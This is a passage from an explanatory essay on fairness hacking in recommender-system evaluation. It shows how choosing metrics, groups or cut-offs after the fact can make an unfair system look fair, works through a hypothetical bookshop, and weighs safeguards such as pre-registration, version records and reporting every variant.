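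Tiny groups probably account for much of this range, as they did for the largest gaps that FairRec found. The score is the largest gap between any two categories, and the smallest category made up only about 0.01 per cent of the data, so in a single county one wrong prediction could push the score close to 1. Not all 28 evaluations are defensible, either. Simson and colleagues included practices common in published research, such as leaving out small groups, which they strongly discourage. Careful evaluators would therefore disagree less than these figures suggest, but someone who wants a particular score still has a lot of freedom in choosing how to evaluate.

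Fairness hacking means using this freedom to make a system look fair. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes two ways an evaluator can do this: keep the metric but change which groups it compares, or try several metrics and report only the one with the desired result. In the paper's analysis of a US medical survey, 8 of 12 metrics indicated bias against Black people and the other 4 against white people.

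Fairness metrics can also give conflicting results without anyone manipulating them. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, gave medium or high scores more often to Black defendants who did not reoffend than to white defendants who did not reoffend. The developer replied that the same score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true when the groups' overall reoffending rates differ, and Meding and Hagendorff don't accuse either side of manipulation.

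### What carries over to recommenders

Recommender teams also add criteria after seeing new kinds of mistakes, since they discover some harms only after launch. An earlier metric couldn't have covered a harm that nobody had thought of.

Relaxing a criterion to suit the model is more worrying. Changing "all" to "most" in a criterion because the model rarely meets the stricter version is like lowering a fairness threshold because the system failed it. Shankar and colleagues' participants had little to gain from relaxing their criteria, since most worked on a task the researchers supplied. A recommender team may have more to gain, because it may need a passing score before it can launch.

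The participants also read individual answers, while a recommender team may look only at a score. A list of recommended engineers with no women suggests a possible harm and a way to measure it, but a failing score shows only that the system failed. A revision prompted by actual recommendations or complaints is therefore more likely to be a correction than one prompted by a failing score.

The multiverse analysis also applies to recommender systems because their teams choose which groups and users to include. They must also choose a cut-off, a position discount and a target. In the earlier four-item example, these choices moved group A's exposure from 20 points below its target to 30 points above it.

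The size of the range in the insurance study doesn't apply to recommenders. Measuring equalised odds requires knowing the right answer for every person, and a recommender team rarely does. A group's share of exposure over millions of lists is also much more stable than an error rate calculated from two people. But a recommender's records don't show how users would have reacted to items they never saw, a problem the census data didn't have.

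### Six tries at a passing score

Suppose a team tests an unfair system on six independent metrics, and the system has a 20 per cent chance of passing each one. The chance that it fails all six is 0.8⁶, or 26 per cent, so it has a 74 per cent chance of passing at least one. If the team reports only a metric that the system passes, it will present an unfair system as fair about three times out of four.

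*Big little lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023) simulated the same problem for statistical tests. When each test had a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, a researcher who tried ten unrelated outcomes got at least one false positive about 40 per cent of the time. Larger samples didn't reduce this figure, but it was lower when the outcomes were correlated.

Correlation between metrics helps because a team has fewer real chances to pass when the same systems tend to pass them all. If two metrics always agree, trying the second doesn't increase the chance of passing. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* gives the general formula for the probability of passing at least one test, which is 1 minus the probability of failing every test. The table applies this formula to the six metrics, assuming that their scores are normally distributed and that every pair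 has the same correlation.

| Correlation between metrics | Chance of at least one pass |
|---|---|
| 0 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 52% |
| 0.8 | 38% |
| 1 | 20% |

The correlation between metrics depends on their type. Rampisela and colleagues found that equal-exposure metrics mostly rank recommenders in the same order, so trying six of them gives much less than six independent chances of a pass. Raj and Ekstrand found no such consensus among group fairness metrics for rankings, where metrics that agreed in one experiment often disagreed in another. Some metrics that combine fairness with relevance produce nearly opposite orders. If two metrics each have a 20 per cent chance of passing a system but never pass the same one, the chance of at least one pass is 40 per cent, compared with 36 per cent if they are independent. However, these studies compared how metrics rank recommenders, not whether recommenders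 pass a threshold, so they don't show which row of the table applies.

Meding and Hagendorff recommend demanding stronger evidence when there are many comparisons, as LinkedIn's alert system does, but this can also hide unfairness. In the medical survey, one metric showed a gap of 12.1 percentage points between racial groups, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 23.8. Correcting for 134 comparisons widened the interval, which then ran from 33.4 points in the same direction to 9.3 points in the other, so the gap was no longer statistically significant. A company that wants to look fair could add comparisons until no gap is significant. Requiring evidence that the gap is small would be safer. If the limit were 5 points, the whole interval would have to be within 5 points of zero, and neither of these intervals is.

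### One metric through three revisions

Suppose an online bookshop recommends ten books to each reader. Its target shares are 60 per cent for large publishers, 30 per cent for small publishers and 10 per cent for self-published authors. The score is the lowest ratio of any group's actual share to its target, and the shop considers 0.8 or more fair. The team revises the metric three times. The table shows the score under every version for the same week's recommendations.

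| Version of the metric | Large publishers | Small publishers | Self-published | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten places | 61% | 30% | 9% | 0.90, fair |
| Top three places | 66% | 28% | 6% | 0.60, unfair |
| Top three places, two smaller groups merged | 66% | 28% | 6% | 0.85, fair |
| Sales, two smaller groups merged | 64% | 32% | 4% | 0.90, fair |

**New cut-off.** The team learns from its logs that most readers see only three books on their phones, so it changes the cut-off to three before calculating the new score. The score gets worse, but the team keeps the change. This is a correction, because the reason for it would have been just as good if the score had improved. If the shop has saved its old lists, it can recalculate their scores for the top three and compare them with the new one.

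A new cut-off can also change a score for purely mathematical reasons. Rampisela and colleagues found that the fairest possible lists could score higher on the uncorrected Jain's index with three places than with five. A team that uses such a metric should first check the best reachable score at each cut-off.

**Merged groups.** A week after the failing score, the team merges small publishers and self-published authors. Together they have 34 per cent of the places and a target of 40 per cent, which gives a score of 0.85. The team says there are too few self-published books for reliable figures. But if the shop has 100,000 readers, self-published authors have 18,000 of the 300,000 top places, which is enough. Nobody suggested the merger when the score was 0.90, so the bad result probably prompted it. The change hides unfairness, because self-published authors still get only 60 per cent of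 their target. The shop can recalculate old scores for the merged groups, but it can return to the three groups only if it keeps separate counts.

**New outcome.** Authors tell the shop that a place in the list is worth little if nobody buys the book, so the team switches to measuring sales that follow a recommendation. This is a good reason to switch, whether the score rises or falls. But the old scores can't be compared with the new ones, because the shop has only just begun to record which sales follow a recommendation. The team also set its threshold for places in the list, and that threshold may not suit sales, which depend more on readers' tastes.

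Measuring sales shows a bigger problem, since self-published authors have only 40 per cent of their target share of sales. But the team still merges the groups, so the reported score rises to 0.90. Switching to sales was a sound revision, but the result looks like an improvement only because of the earlier, unsound decision to merge the groups.

An outsider can't see what a team would have done with a different result, but can check how the team's past revisions to the metric changed the score on the same recommendations. If each revision were equally likely to raise or lower the score, the chance of six in a row all raising it would be 1 in 64. Such a run may have an innocent explanation, but the team should be able to give it.

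### Safeguards

Several safeguards could make it easier to tell corrections from fairness hacking. The table lists the closest evidence from recommenders.

| Safeguard | Evidence from recommenders | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the aim and threshold beforehand | Meta's housing settlement fixed its targets | It can lock in a poor metric |
| Numbering versions and recording reasons | None, only proposals | A team can invent the reason afterwards |
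| Recomputing old versions | Rampisela and colleagues scored the same lists with original and corrected metrics | It requires saved lists and group data |
| Keeping fresh data aside | Google checked its training penalty on unused pairs, but not a revised metric | New data reflects past recommendations |
| Reporting all variants | Rampisela and colleagues varied the settings of their joint score | Many scores can bury a problem |

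These cases show that most of the safeguards are workable. None of the cases compares teams that used a safeguard with teams that didn't, so it is unknown how much fairness hacking the safeguards would prevent.

Fixing the aim and threshold beforehand works only if someone checks the final report against the plan. Stefan and Schönbrodt cite an analysis of Cochrane reviews, which summarise medical research. It found that 46.8 per cent made a major change to their outcomes after submitting a protocol.

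The proposal to number versions comes partly from work on language models. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends recording the reason for every change to a prompt and running the full set of tests before using the new one. If the bookshop had kept such a record for its metric, anyone could have seen that the shop merged the groups a week after a failing score.

Recomputing scores for old versions separates a change in the system from a change in the formula, but it isn't enough when the relevance ratings come from people, whose standards may shift. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated ideas in two rounds. The AI's ideas seemed better in the second round, but people also rated an unchanged human idea 0.44 points higher. After the researchers subtracted each person's change in rating for that idea, no clear improvement remained. A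 recommender team could check for the same drift by asking people to rate some old items again.

A team can reduce overfitting by revising the metric on one set of users and reporting it on another, reserved set. The team has to replace the reserved data from time to time, because it gradually adapts its metric to any data it keeps checking. New data from a recommender also reflects earlier changes to the system. The team could see this effect by comparing with a small group of users who never get those changes, like the 2 per cent of members LinkedIn left out of its experiments.

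Reporting all variants is closest to a multiverse analysis. In their October 2026 study, Rampisela and colleagues calculated their joint score of fairness and relevance with several distance formulas and several weights for fairness. Simson and colleagues point out that evaluating one finished model in many ways takes little computing power. For the bookshop, three outcomes and two ways of grouping sellers give six scores:

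| | Three separate groups | Two smaller groups merged |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten places | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Top three places | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Sales | 0.40 | 0.90 |

Every score with merged groups passes, while two of the three with separate groups fail, so readers can easily see from the table that the merging needs checking. This would be harder with hundreds of variants. Meding and Hagendorff add that different metrics express different ideas of fairness, so a report of all of them will contain contradictions. They suggest that teams report the metrics they can justify and explain why they dismissed any others they show. Simson and colleagues also warn against using a multiverse analysis to search for the best score.

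### The objection to freezing a metric

Banning metric changes after testing begins would be the strictest safeguard, but a fixed metric misses harms that nobody foresaw. Shankar and colleagues suspect that criteria never fully settle, in which case this problem would be permanent. Meta's settlement is a partial example, because its targets were already binding when critics objected that its metric counts impressions instead of people.

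A team can avoid this by adding new versions of the metric while keeping the old one. The old version, unchanged, determines whether the system passes until a new version replaces it on a date the team set before seeing the new version's score. Until then, the team can still act on a newly discovered harm. The bookshop could have started measuring sales for three separate groups as soon as authors complained, while still reporting the failing score of 0.60 for the top three places.
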